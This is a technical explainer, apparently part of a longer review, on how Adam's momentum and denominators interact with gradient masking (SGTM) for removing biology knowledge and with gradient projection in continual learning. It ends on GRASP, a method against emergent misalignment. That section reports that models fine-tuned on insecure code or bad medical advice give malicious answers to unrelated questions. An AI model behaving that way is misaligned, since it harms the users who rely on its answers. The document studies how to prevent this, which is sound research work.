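In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of parameters instead of the signals between neurons. The drawbacks of blocking the signal at a neuron are that it also cuts off the earlier layers and doesn't stop forget data from updating the weights that carry the neuron's output onwards.

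A developer first divides the model's parameters into forget parameters and retain parameters. Each transformer block has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a layer of neurons. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 heads in every block as forget parameters, along with 64 of 2,048 neurons per block in their 64-million-parameter model and 64 of 4,096 in their 254-million-parameter model. The rest are retain parameters. Training then treats three kinds of data differently.

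| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that receive a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Normal | Retain gradients set to zero | Forget |
| Labelled retain | Forget parameters set to zero | Normal | Retain |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |

The labelled retain data train the model to work without its forget parameters. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero for good.

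The 64-million-parameter model was trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. Shilov and colleagues moved a varying share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data, to imitate a classifier that misses some. To measure leakage, they estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on Spanish, and divided that by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. With 20% of the Spanish data unlabelled, SGTM's model had trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask, and it did as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% unlabelled, and it fell as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters.

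These figures probably understate leakage somewhat. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which raises the loss without removing any knowledge. The higher loss would make it look as if the model had learned from fewer tokens. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results by training a small adjustment to the output scores, but they left the correction out of the leakage measurements to keep the comparison between model sizes simple.

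Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set. At any given loss on general topics, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either of two data filters, the stricter of which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Its final loss on general topics matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute (6% in some parts of the paper). They also fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other text. The SGTM model took 350 steps to return to the biology loss of an unfiltered model, the same as the model trained with the stricter filter. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activations on forget data, took 50. Part of SGTM's resistance might come from its being a slightly worse model overall, since a weakly filtered model with a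 similar starting loss on general topics took about as many steps as SGTM.

The appendices list AdamW for both sets of experiments, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$, weight decay of 0.1, and peak learning rates of $5 \times 10^{-3}$ for the stories and $6 \times 10^{-3}$ for Wikipedia. The code repository, safety-research's *Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM)*, confirms that the masks are applied before the optimizer, so SGTM has a shared denominator. The results therefore include any effect AdamW has on the masking, and the method still worked on these small models. The results don't show how much better or worse it would work with another optimizer, because neither Shilov and colleagues nor Cloud and colleagues changed the optimizer alone.

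### How far a masked parameter moves

In SGTM's code, each training step uses only one kind of data. On a labelled forget step, every retain parameter has a gradient of exactly zero but still changes.

Suppose a parameter has had a steady gradient $g$ for long enough that $m = g$ and $v = g^2$, and then a mask sets the gradient to zero on every step. After $k$ masked steps the averages are

$$m = \beta_1^k\, g, \qquad v = \beta_2^k\, g^2$$

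and Adam's step, as a fraction of a full step, is $m/\sqrt{v} = r^k$ with $r = \beta_1/\sqrt{\beta_2}$. The total movement after masking begins is the sum of a geometric series:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} r^k = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $r$ is 0.9005, which gives the nine full steps mentioned earlier. SGTM's $\beta_2$ of 0.95 raises the total to about 12 because the denominator shrinks faster. With both decay rates at 0.95, the parameter moves a total of about 38 full steps after masking. Equal decay rates reduce the error from slowly changing gradients, as the previous section explained, but they also make a masked parameter move further.

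These totals are worst cases. If noise had already reduced the parameter's steps to a fifth of full size, the parameter coasts only a fifth as far. At SGTM's settings, the steps also shrink to below 1% of their starting size within 60 steps. But SGTM's learning rates are high, and twelve full steps at $6 \times 10^{-3}$ add up to 0.07, which is several times the size of many weights in a small transformer.

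Isolated masked steps have a milder effect. The parameter takes 92% of a full step on the masked batch and slightly smaller steps for a while afterwards. Masking a random half of all steps reduces a parameter's average movement by about 29% under Adam (by the square-root rule), compared with 50% under SGD. The unmasked data therefore have an effectively higher learning rate than the developer set.

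Decoupled weight decay continues for as long as the mask does. Each step multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so after $n$ steps at a constant learning rate the fraction left is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}$$

At $\eta = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight masked throughout shrinks to $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its initial size in 10,000 steps. If the learning rate varies, $\eta n$ becomes the sum of the learning rates over the run. The Wikipedia experiment used a linear warm-up and a cosine schedule that ends at zero, which makes this sum about 29. A weight masked throughout that run would shrink to about 5% of its initial size. In the story experiment, which was longer, it would shrink to less than a thousandth.

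No parameter in SGTM is masked on every batch, so updates from the batches where it is unmasked can rebuild what weight decay removes. The risk is greater for a developer who permanently masks a set of weights to preserve them, and it arises mostly in pretraining. At a fine-tuning learning rate of $10^{-5}$, decay over the same 10,000 steps would shrink the weights by only 1%.

### What the movement carries

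When a retain parameter coasts during a forget step in SGTM, the movement is no sign that forget knowledge has leaked. It breaks the rule that forget data do not update retain parameters only if one reads the rule literally. The movement comes from $m$, which contains gradients from earlier retain and unlabelled batches but none from labelled forget data, because the program zeroed those before the optimizer ran. The retain parameters would move in exactly the same way on that step if the forget batch were different. Weight decay does not depend on the batch either.

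Unlabelled data are an exception, but a mask would not have blocked them anyway. When an unlabelled batch contains forget text, its gradient enters $m$ and affects updates over the next few dozen steps, some of which may be forget steps. Coasting changes the timing of that effect. Coasting would matter more if a developer switched on a mask partway through training, for instance after finding out that a data source was harmful. The last gradients from that source would still be in $m$, so it would be sensible to reset $m$ for the protected parameters.

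With a mask on the wrong side of the optimizer, forget knowledge does leak. A developer who notices coasting might decide to leave the gradients alone and block the parameter's update instead. The weight then stays perfectly still on the forget step, but the forget gradient has entered $m$. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a gradient has 10% of its total effect on the step where it arrives and 90% on later steps. Blocking the first step stops only the 10%. If the mask covers a random fraction $q$ of steps and $v$ is roughly constant, the share of a forget gradient that gets through is

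$$\beta_1(1-q)$$

Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens. If it also made up 3.7% of the steps, this mistake would let through 87% of every biology gradient. In the story experiment, where about half the examples were Spanish, the mistake would let through 45%.

Masking updates can also be useful outside safety work. In *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026) skipped the updates of randomly chosen blocks of parameters half the time, doubled the remaining updates, and still updated $m$ and $v$ with every gradient. In a model with 130 million parameters, perplexity fell from 22.64 with RMSProp alone to 21.81. The researchers wanted the skipped gradients to affect later updates, so a safety developer who copied their code would get the leak described above. Because random masking can improve a model by itself, some of a routing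 method's effect on the retain loss could have the same cause.

On retain steps, the forget parameters have zero gradients because the forward pass sets those parameters to zero, but momentum from forget and unlabelled batches keeps updating them. These updates carry forget knowledge, but into parameters that the developer will delete. They cannot affect the retain batch's gradients, since the forget parameters are not used in that forward pass. They matter somewhat more if the developer also wants to use the full model before deletion, for example to give vetted biologists access. In the standard set-up, SGTM's full model was already poor at biology, equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, mainly because so few parameters could learn from labelled biology text. Looser masks cut this penalty to 30%, and deletion still removed most of the biology knowledge.

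A raw denominator, as in Ward and colleagues' method, by design lets a little information about the forget data reach the retain parameters. The unmodified forget gradients enter these parameters' $v$ as squares, so they can change how far each parameter moves on later steps but cannot reverse its direction. It is unknown whether a model could learn anything useful this way, though it seems unlikely.

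### Gradient norms as evidence for absorption

Low leakage shows that the retain parameters learned little from unlabelled forget data. To find out why, Shilov and colleagues took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels in the story experiment and computed its gradients on individual test stories without masks. For each group of parameters, they divided the length of the gradient by the length of the parameter vector and treated the result as the relative change that a story would cause in those parameters.

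Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English stories did the opposite. Shilov and colleagues took this to confirm absorption. But the retain parameters' gradients were only slightly smaller for Spanish stories than for English ones. They acknowledged that this seems at odds with the low leakage, and suggested that the gradients' direction matters as well as their size.

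The optimizer is another possible reason. Under plain SGD, relative gradient size is proportional to relative change. Under AdamW, a story's contribution to a parameter's movement depends on its gradient divided by $\sqrt{v}$, which differs between parameters. Suppose an unlabelled Spanish story gives one forget parameter and one retain parameter the same gradient, 0.01. If $\sqrt{v}$ is 0.02 for the forget parameter and 0.1 for the retain parameter, the story's contribution is five times larger in the forget parameter. Swapping the two values of $\sqrt{v}$ would make it five times larger in the retain parameter instead.

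One can argue for a bias in either direction. Most retain parameters receive sizeable gradients from ordinary text, so their $v$ stays large. Forget parameters that specialize receive little gradient from it, so their $v$ is small between forget batches and each forget example moves them further. If so, Adam would strengthen absorption, and the gradient norms would understate it.

But some weights among the retain parameters may respond only to forget text. The mask removes their labelled forget gradients, so the square-root rule applies, and they would learn from missed examples much faster than under SGD. A raw denominator would prevent this, because the labelled forget gradients would still count towards $v$. The leakage results suggest that such weights were few or unimportant in the 64-million-parameter model, or that absorption left them little to learn. All of this is conjecture based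 on the update rule, and testing it would require comparing the two denominators with everything else unchanged.

The norms have other limits. A group's gradient norm depends mostly on its largest entries, while Adam gives small and large entries steps of similar size. Dividing by the parameter norm makes the result depend on weight decay, which affects that norm. The measurement is also taken on a finished model, so it doesn't directly test absorption, which is a claim about how knowledge ends up in one place during training.

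To measure absorption directly, a developer could save the model, $m$ and $v$ at several points in training. From each saved state, they would train twice on otherwise identical batches, once with a few unlabelled forget examples in the first batch and once with ordinary examples in their place. Each run should last about 100 steps, because most of a gradient's effect on the parameters comes after the step in which it is computed. The difference between the two final models shows how far the forget examples moved each group of parameters. A large parameter change doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned much, so the developer would also delete the forget parameters from both models and compare their losses on forget text. If absorption is real, the forget examples should move mainly the forget parameters, and after deletion the model trained on those examples should do barely better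 on forget text than the other model. Repeating the measurement with a raw denominator would show how much of the effect depends on Adam.

### Implementing a mask in PyTorch

PyTorch, the software library behind most of this research, distinguishes between a gradient of zero and no gradient, which it writes as None. According to the official documentation page *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, its optimizers take a step when the gradient is zero but skip the parameter when it is None. A step with a zero gradient still applies momentum and weight decay, while skipping leaves the weight, $m$ and $v$ unchanged. Skipping also stops weight decay, as a user reading the source code pointed out in the forum thread *Weight decay*.

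Setting the gradient to None would suit most masks, but it works only on a whole tensor, the block of numbers that PyTorch stores as one parameter. In the thread *Parameters with zero .grad change in value*, a user tried to freeze some of a layer's weights by setting part of the gradient to None and got an error. SGTM's masks also cover only part of a layer, since 64 neurons share a weight matrix with all the others. The SGTM code has an option to store the forget and retain weights as separate tensors, which safety-research notes has no effect on training. That holds as long as the masked gradients are zeros. If a developer uses the option and also replaces the zeros with None, the masked weights no longer coast or decay on masked steps.

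Code can also switch between None and zero gradients by accident. By default, PyTorch now resets gradients to None before each step. If the forward pass skips a module for a batch, the module's gradients stay None and its parameters don't change. If the code instead runs the module and multiplies its output by zero, the predictions are identical, but the gradients are zero and momentum keeps changing the parameters.

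Separate tensors also allow separate parameter groups, each with its own learning rate and weight decay, or separate optimizers. If the retain and forget parameters have their own optimizers, the program can skip the retain optimizer on forget steps. The retain parameters' averages then do not change on those steps, as if the forget batch had never been in the data, and the permitted data no longer get the higher effective learning rate described above. This comes closest to what a mask does under plain SGD.

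Pausing the averages may harm training. When Joo and colleagues updated the averages only for unmasked blocks in their 130-million-parameter model, perplexity rose sharply and stayed high for all 20,000 steps. Scaling down the updates restored stability, but the model still did worse than with averages updated on every step. Their masks were random, covered half of all blocks and were combined with doubled updates, so a mask on 4% of steps may well cause no trouble. It is still worth watching the training loss after making this change.

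For masks inside a tensor, the usual advice is to let the optimizer run and then copy the old values back, as a reply in the forum thread *Updating Selected parameters in each epoch* suggests. This stops coasting and decay exactly, but it also discards any effect the permitted gradients would have had on that step. Most importantly, the program must still zero the masked gradients before the optimizer runs. Copying back the weights while leaving those gradients in place is the leaky arrangement described earlier. Setting a group's learning rate to zero for one step has the same weakness.

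Mixed batches avoid most of these problems. The program computes the gradients for the forget examples, zeroes the entries for the retain parameters, adds the gradients for the other examples, and then runs the optimizer once. The retain parameters get a gradient on every step, so they never move on momentum alone. The zeroing has to come before the addition, because zeroing the sum would also erase the gradients that the retain parameters are allowed to learn from.

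The type of weight decay also matters. PyTorch's ordinary Adam applies weight decay as an L2 penalty unless the developer turns on the option for decoupled decay, and the L2 penalty shrinks permanently masked weights much faster than decoupled decay does. Cloud and colleagues describe the optimizer for their story experiment as Adam with weight decay of 0.1, which doesn't make clear which type they used, so anyone reproducing the result would need to check the code.

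| What the program does on a forget step | Retain weights on that step | Retain averages | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroes the gradient, then runs the optimizer | Coast and decay | Shrink towards zero | Permanently masked weights fade |
| Sets the gradient to None, or skips the optimizer | Still | Unchanged | Unstable training loss |
| Zeroes the gradient, runs the optimizer, restores the weights | Still | Shrink towards zero | Slower learning from permitted data |
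| Leaves the gradient, then restores the weights or blocks the update | Still | Take in forget gradients | Forget data change the weights on later steps |

The obvious test is to compare the weights before and after a masked step. In the thread *How to freeze or fix the specific(subset, partial) weight in convolution filter*, a user did this and found that a masked weight stayed unchanged only after they set both momentum and weight decay to zero. The test detects movement caused by momentum or weight decay, but it misses the leak in the arrangement in the last row of the table.

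A second test detects the leak. The developer saves the training state, runs one labelled forget batch followed by about 20 labelled retain batches, and records the retain weights. They then reload the state, replace the text in the forget batch, and run the same retain batches again. SGTM sets the forget parameters to zero on retain batches, so the forget text should not affect the retain weights, and the two sets of weights should be identical if the hardware and software are deterministic. The developer has to freeze parameters that learn from both kinds of data, such as the word embeddings in the story experiment, during the test. With a raw denominator, the weights will probably differ slightly, because the squared forget gradients affect later step sizes. The test should work for any method that masks whole steps, including the version with added modules that Anthropic has since described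 for models of up to 5 billion parameters, provided the retain batches run with the forget modules switched off.

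## Projecting gradients away from protected directions

A mask protects whole parameters, but most parameters in a language model contribute to many abilities. Gradient projection instead protects a direction, which is a fixed pattern of changes across many parameters. The training program removes this pattern from each new gradient, but Adam then rescales each parameter separately, which can put some of the pattern back.

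As before, the program replaces a gradient $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g - \alpha\,UU^\top g$$

The columns of $U$ are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The strength $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gradient's component along these directions that the projection removes. Under plain SGD, the parameters' movement along them shrinks by the same fraction.

### Two parameters, worked by hand

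Suppose a model has two parameters, the protected direction is $(2, 1)$, and every batch gives the gradient $(3, -1)$. This gradient is the sum of $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$, which are perpendicular, so full projection leaves $(1, -2)$. SGD's step is proportional to the projected gradient, so it does not move the parameters along the protected direction.

Adam divides each entry by the root mean square of its own past values, here 1 and 2, so its steady step is proportional to $(1, -1)$. (The actual steps point the opposite way, which makes no difference here.) The share of the step's length that lies along the protected direction is

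$$\frac{(1,-1)\cdot(2,1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{5}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

Without the projection, Adam would have turned $(3, -1)$ into $(1, -1)$ as well. In this example, then, the projection has no effect whatsoever.

| Method | Step proportional to | Share of length along $(2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, no projection | $(3, -1)$ | 71% |
| SGD, projected gradient | $(1, -2)$ | 0% |
| Adam, no projection | $(1, -1)$ | 32% |
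| Adam, projected gradient, shared denominator | $(1, -1)$ | 32% |
| Adam, projected gradient, raw denominator | $(1/3, -2)$ | 29%, the opposite way |
| Adam, projection applied to the finished step | $(0.6, -1.2)$ | 0% |

A raw denominator doesn't solve this problem. It divides $(1, -2)$ by 3 and 1, the sizes of the unmodified gradient's entries, and the resulting step still moves the parameters along the protected direction, though the opposite way. Any denominator that differs between parameters can cause this movement. Among the Adam versions, only projecting the finished step removes it exactly, because nothing rescales the step afterwards.

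*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives a general formula for the leak. Let $n$ be the protected direction, $D$ the diagonal matrix of Adam's multipliers $1/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$, and $\bar d$ a single typical multiplier. If the first moment $m$ has no component along $n$, then

$$n^\top D m = m^\top (D - \bar d I)\, n$$

The leak disappears when every parameter has the same multiplier, and its upper limit grows with the spread of the multipliers.

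The leak is usually smaller than in a two-parameter example. The right-hand side is a sum over all parameters, and its terms mostly cancel if the protected direction is unrelated to the pattern of gradient signs and sizes. In a matrix with a million entries, the step's component along a random direction would typically be about a thousandth of the step's length. The leak is larger when the protected direction is correlated with that pattern, and a developer can find out whether it is only by measuring.

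### How Adam cancels a partial projection

Partial projection has a different weakness, which is easiest to see when the protected direction coincides with a single parameter. Projection then multiplies that parameter's gradient by $1-\alpha$ on all data, so this is uniform attenuation. With a shared denominator, the second moment settles at

$$v = (1-\alpha)^2\,E[g^2]$$

Adam multiplies the first moment by $\eta/\sqrt{v}$, leaving out epsilon. This multiplier is the parameter's effective learning rate, and compared with its value under a raw denominator it has grown by

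$$\frac{\eta/\big((1-\alpha)\sqrt{E[g^2]}\big)}{\eta/\sqrt{E[g^2]}} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the first moment halves and the effective learning rate doubles, so the step stays the same size. If the denominator is computed from the raw gradient instead, the effective learning rate doesn't change and the step halves as intended. At $\alpha = 1$ the gradient is zero, so there is nothing to scale up and full projection works for a direction like this one.

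For a direction spread over many parameters, the formula is an approximation. Hu and colleagues, who derived it, call it a "scalar surrogate" and say it is exact only when the direction lines up with a parameter axis.

### Measurements in continual learning

In April 2026, Hu and colleagues tested the idea in continual learning. They trained their main model, which had 256 million parameters, on eight kinds of text one after another, including Wikipedia, news, books, code comments and medical abstracts, with 45 million tokens of each. At each change of domain, they used recent gradients to extract a few protected directions for every group of parameters. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a domain's best score to its score at the end of training.

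They first checked the optimizer's internal state. In a run with two tasks and $\alpha = 0.5$, the effective learning rate along the old task's directions was 2.14 times as high with a shared denominator as with a raw one, close to the predicted 2.0. Across eight strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, the measured ratio was within 8% of the prediction. They took the readings 1,500 to 2,000 steps after the switch, which gave the second moment, with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, time to adjust.

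They then varied separately which gradient entered each moment, again with $\alpha = 0.5$:

| Gradient in the first moment | Gradient in the second moment | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw (ordinary Adam) | 12.6 |
| Raw | Projected | 12.1 |
| Projected | Projected (shared denominator) | 11.0 |
| Projected | Raw (raw denominator) | 9.1 |

Each figure is the mean of three runs, with a spread of 0.2 to 0.3. Projection reduced forgetting by 1.6 with a shared denominator and by 3.5 with a raw one. Adam therefore removed about half of the method's benefit, whereas it would have removed all of it if the formula held exactly. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA adapters, forgetting was 21.9 without projection, 13.2 with a shared denominator and 10.5 with a raw one, so the shared denominator, which is the default, kept about three quarters of the benefit.

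To test whether the effective learning rate caused the difference, Hu and colleagues kept the shared arrangement but multiplied the squared gradients entering $v$ by about 4.3. This lowered the effective learning rate along the old directions from 2.11 to 1.08 times its value in the raw-denominator version, and forgetting fell from 11.0 to 9.4. They also multiplied the squared gradients in the raw-denominator version by 0.90, which raised its forgetting from 9.1 to 9.5. They conclude that the effective learning rate explains roughly 80% of the gap in forgetting.

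This is the best causal evidence in the paper, but smaller steps could also explain the result. As the paper writes the formula, the factor of 4.3 applies to every parameter, protected or not. That would halve all of Adam's steps, just like halving the learning rate, and smaller steps tend to reduce forgetting on their own. However, the model adapted to new domains equally well in all four arrangements, which would be odd if the learning rate had effectively halved. A run with a shared denominator and half the learning rate would settle the question.

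### When a raw denominator makes things worse

In the next experiment, Hu and colleagues chose sequences of domains whose gradients overlapped heavily. They define overlap as the share of the new gradient's squared length that lies in the protected directions:

$$s = \frac{\|U^\top g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

The results did not favour the raw denominator by itself.

| Method at high overlap | Forgetting |
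|---|---|
| No projection | 13.2 |
| FOPNG, a published projection method, shared denominator | 12.8 |
| Adam-NSCL, a published projection method, shared denominator | 12.5 |
| Replaying 0.5% of old data | 11.6 |
| Raw denominator, fixed strength | 14.1 |
| Shared denominator, adaptive strength | 10.8 |
| Raw denominator, adaptive strength | 9.4 |

With a fixed strength of 0.5, a raw denominator was worse than no protection at all. The same projection with a shared denominator scored 12.6. The adaptive version, which Hu and colleagues call Adaptive-OGP, changes the strength as training goes on:

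1. At each step, compute $s$ and keep a running average $\bar s$ over roughly the last hundred steps.
2. Set $\alpha = 0.5\,(1 - \bar s)$.
3. Subtract that fraction of the gradient along the leading protected direction, and less along directions that mattered less for the old task.
4. Put the modified gradient into $m$ and the raw gradient into $v$, and take an ordinary Adam step.

The median overlap in this test was 0.52, which gives a strength of 0.24, so the repair works largely by projecting less. Switching from fixed to adaptive strength improved the raw-denominator version by 4.7, while changing the denominator improved the adaptive-strength version by 1.4.

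A likely reason is that overlapping domains need the same directions, so training along them may help both. A separate experiment in the paper supports this. As the researchers mixed more old data into the new domain, forgetting fell from 12.6 to 6.9 without projection, but rose above 12 with a fixed-strength projection, whichever denominator they used. If so, the projection itself causes the problem at high overlap, and a shared denominator helps by weakening it.

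High overlap is uncommon in ordinary sequences, where 12.3% of transitions had an overlap above 0.4 and 2.6% above 0.5, compared with 93.8% and 70.4% in the high-overlap test. However, the adaptive method's advantage also grew with the number of domains. After sixteen ordinary domains, it scored 10.2, compared with 14.7 for the better of the two published projection methods.

### Results that do not fit the explanation

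Plain SGD with momentum has no second moment, so changing the denominator should make no difference to it. Hu and colleagues nevertheless report a gain:

| Optimizer | Standard projection | Hu and colleagues' version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.0 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| AdamW | 10.8 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Adafactor, which stores a compressed second moment | 10.6 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| SGD with momentum | 11.8 | 10.9 | 0.9 |

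The two versions must therefore differ in something besides the denominator. Hu and colleagues attribute the 0.9 to protecting the first moment. If the same difference exists under Adam, it could account for nearly half of Adam's gain. In a transformer with 350 million parameters, the gain was 1.1 under SGD with momentum and 1.5 under Adam, so the denominator would account for only 0.4. They call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive" because Adam and SGD differ in other ways.

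Combining a raw first moment with a projected second moment leaves the numerator of Adam's update at full size and shrinks the denominator, so the model should move further than usual along the old directions and forget more than with ordinary Adam. Instead it forgot less, scoring 12.1 against ordinary Adam's 12.6. Another table in the same paper gives 13.4 for what appears to be the same configuration, which fits the theory, and the paper does not explain the difference. The anomaly recurs when the method shrinks the gradients of important parameters instead of projecting. In that case, combining a raw first moment with a second moment computed from the shrunken gradients scored 11.8, again below 12.6.

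Forgetting also responds strangely to $\alpha$. With a raw denominator, it was 10.0 at a strength of 0.1 and 8.6 at 0.8. Removing the first tenth of the protected gradient appears to have reduced forgetting by 2.6, and removing another seven tenths by only 1.4. A proportional reduction in movement is unlikely to produce that pattern, so some of the benefit probably comes from another part of the procedure. The paper describes this sweep as using two tasks in one place and eight domains in another, but the values at 0.5 match those of the eight-domain test.

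The paper's correlations add little evidence because each rests on four configurations. Hu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the effective learning rate and forgetting when only the denominator varies, and 0.98 in the matching experiment. One of the four configurations in the first set mixed 75% of the raw second moment with 25% of the projected one. Its reported effective learning rate is 1.63 times the raw-denominator value, but the mixture should give about 1.11 times. Replacing 1.63 with 1.11 still yields a correlation of 0.95, which shows how easily four points can produce a high correlation.

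It is also unclear how a few protected directions could change so many denominators. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a projection removes three quarters of the squared gradient inside the protected directions and nothing outside them. Mean overlaps in four ordinary domain transitions ranged from 0.11 to 0.31, so the projection would lower the sum of $v$ over all parameters by about 8% to 23%. The researchers measured a roughly fourfold drop along the old directions, which suggests that these directions were concentrated in a small share of the parameters. If a model's protected directions were spread more evenly, the shared and raw denominators would be nearly equal and the choice between them would matter less.

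The mechanism is still well supported, because Adam's equations guarantee the cancellation for directions that line up with parameters, and the raw denominator did better in nearly every comparison at low overlap. But it is unclear how much of the improvement the mechanism explains. Hu and colleagues describe the inflated effective learning rate as one contributing mechanism, and they treat any extension to sign-based optimizers such as Lion as a hypothesis. Their method requires knowing roughly when one task ends and the next begins, and they tested it only on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also warn that protecting old directions preserves old behaviour even when it is biased or unsafe.

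### Projecting the step instead of the gradient

A developer who wants no movement along a protected direction can let Adam compute its step, then project that direction out of the step before applying it. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) also projects the optimizer's update rather than the gradient. The projection has to cover the whole change, including leftover momentum and AdamW's weight decay, or these will still move the parameters along the protected direction.

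*UP-MOPD* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares projection before and after AdamW. Its method trains one student model to imitate several specialist teachers. To prevent updates from raising the loss for any teacher, it projects a step only when the gradients predict such an increase. The order of projection and optimizer matters with AdamW but not with SGD. In the paper's example, two teachers' gradients are $(2,-1)$ and $(0,3)$, with mean $(1,1)$. A step against the mean lowers both losses, but if the optimizer scales the first parameter's step by 0.1, the first teacher's loss rises.

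In a real run, the check on the unprojected gradient and the check on AdamW's proposed step disagreed on 9.99% of 1,391 steps with data for both a medical and a general teacher. The gradient passed but the step failed on 1.65% of steps, while the gradient failed but the step was harmless on 8.34%. A method that checked only gradients would therefore mostly have erred by intervening unnecessarily. Momentum and weight decay also contribute to these disagreements, so these percentages do not measure the effect of Adam's division alone.

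Zhu and colleagues' student averaged 60.03 across eight benchmarks when they projected the step, 59.00 when they projected the gradient, and 59.13 with no projection. In a second setting with three teachers, it scored 32.67 when they projected the step and 31.63 when they projected the gradient. The first set of scores averages three late checkpoints, which gives little indication of how much results vary between runs, and a one-point difference could be partly chance.

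Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, found a far larger difference in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to label text with codes, then tested whether it still gave the correct answers it had given before. Their projection removed part of the gradient or step only when that part would raise the loss on 48 old examples. They recalculated the old examples' gradient at every step, and used the same examples, data and starting point whether they projected the gradient or the step. One version used a single constraint for the average loss on all the old examples, and another used a separate constraint for each category of old behaviour.

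| Projection | Old answers kept, original test | Old answers kept, stricter new tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.43% | 3.65% |
| Before Adam, one constraint | 97.83% | 54.58% |
| After Adam, one constraint | 7.07% | 3.65% |
| Before Adam, constraint per category | 96.74% | 77.40% |
| After Adam, constraint per category | 70.65% | 24.27% |

These are means over eight runs. The original test had only 23 questions, but the same placement also did better on the two new tests, which had 60 questions each. The model learned the new task about equally well in every case.

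When projection came after Adam, the steps met their constraint but still failed to protect the answers. One reason is that a gradient describes the loss only for very small steps. For example, the loss $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ has gradient $(1, 0)$ at the point $(1, 0)$. A step of $(0, a)$ is at right angles to that gradient, yet it raises the loss from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12(1+a^2)$. Another reason is that the average loss on old examples can stay level while some answers become wrong. Separate constraints greatly improved projection after Adam, which suggests that much of the problem was the choice of what to protect.

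Why projection before Adam did so well is less clear. A plausible explanation is that it changes $m$ and $v$ as well as the current step, which keeps harmful gradients from building up in the momentum and pushing against the constraint on every later step. However, the experiment did not separate the effects of $m$ and $v$, and it had no version with a denominator computed from raw gradients. The result also depended heavily on when training stopped. With one constraint before Adam, the share of old answers kept fell to 29.89% after 16 updates and was still 36.96% after 64, before recovering to 97.83% at update 128.

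Ma and colleagues describe Adam-NSCL as a method that projects Adam's updates, but Hu and colleagues class it among the methods with a shared denominator and used an adapted version of its official code. The 12.5 in the high-overlap test may therefore not represent the method as originally designed. A method's name may not show where the projection happens, so it is worth checking the code when comparing projection methods.

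### GRASP: projection against an unwanted trait

The experiments so far used projection to protect ordinary skills. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a safety problem. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior more broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The paper's method, GRASP, is meant to let the model learn the task without picking up the trait that comes with it.

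GRASP fine-tunes the model twice. The first run is an ordinary one with LoRA adapters. For each weight matrix, the program then finds the strongest single pattern in the change $\Delta W$ that the adapter has made, using a singular value decomposition. This pattern has the form $uv^\top$, where $v$ picks out a feature of the layer's input and $u$ is the change it causes in the output. The program discards the first adapter and trains a new one, subtracting the pattern from the gradient $G$ of each matrix at every step:

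$$\tilde G = G - (u^\top G v)\,uv^\top$$

This is full projection ($\alpha = 1$), applied before AdamW. It prevents new learning along the pattern but leaves what the original model already had there, which may be useful for the task.

The method doesn't require labels for the unwanted trait. It relies on the trait being much the same in every training example, so that its gradients add up along one direction, while the gradients from a varied task spread over many. If that assumption fails, the strongest pattern in the gradients may be the task, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the pattern before removing anything.

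They tested GRASP on three problems. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code, ordinary fine-tuning made 4.0% of coherent answers to general questions misaligned, or 59.1% by a looser count that includes incoherent answers. GRASP brought both to 0.0%, and the model still wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% without changing how closely the model followed the training style on medical questions.

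The third problem was political drift. After fine-tuning on financial posts chosen to lean right, the same small model's score for right-leaning answers on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. Its financial advice scored 0.77 out of 5 without GRASP and 0.99 with it. The original model had scored 1.69, so both kinds of fine-tuning made its advice worse.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recognized that projecting the gradient does not exactly constrain AdamW's step, and they checked the result. For each of 196 matrices in the medical model, they measured how much of the final change lay along the forbidden pattern:

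$$\rho = \frac{|u^\top \Delta W\, v|}{\|\Delta W\|_F}$$

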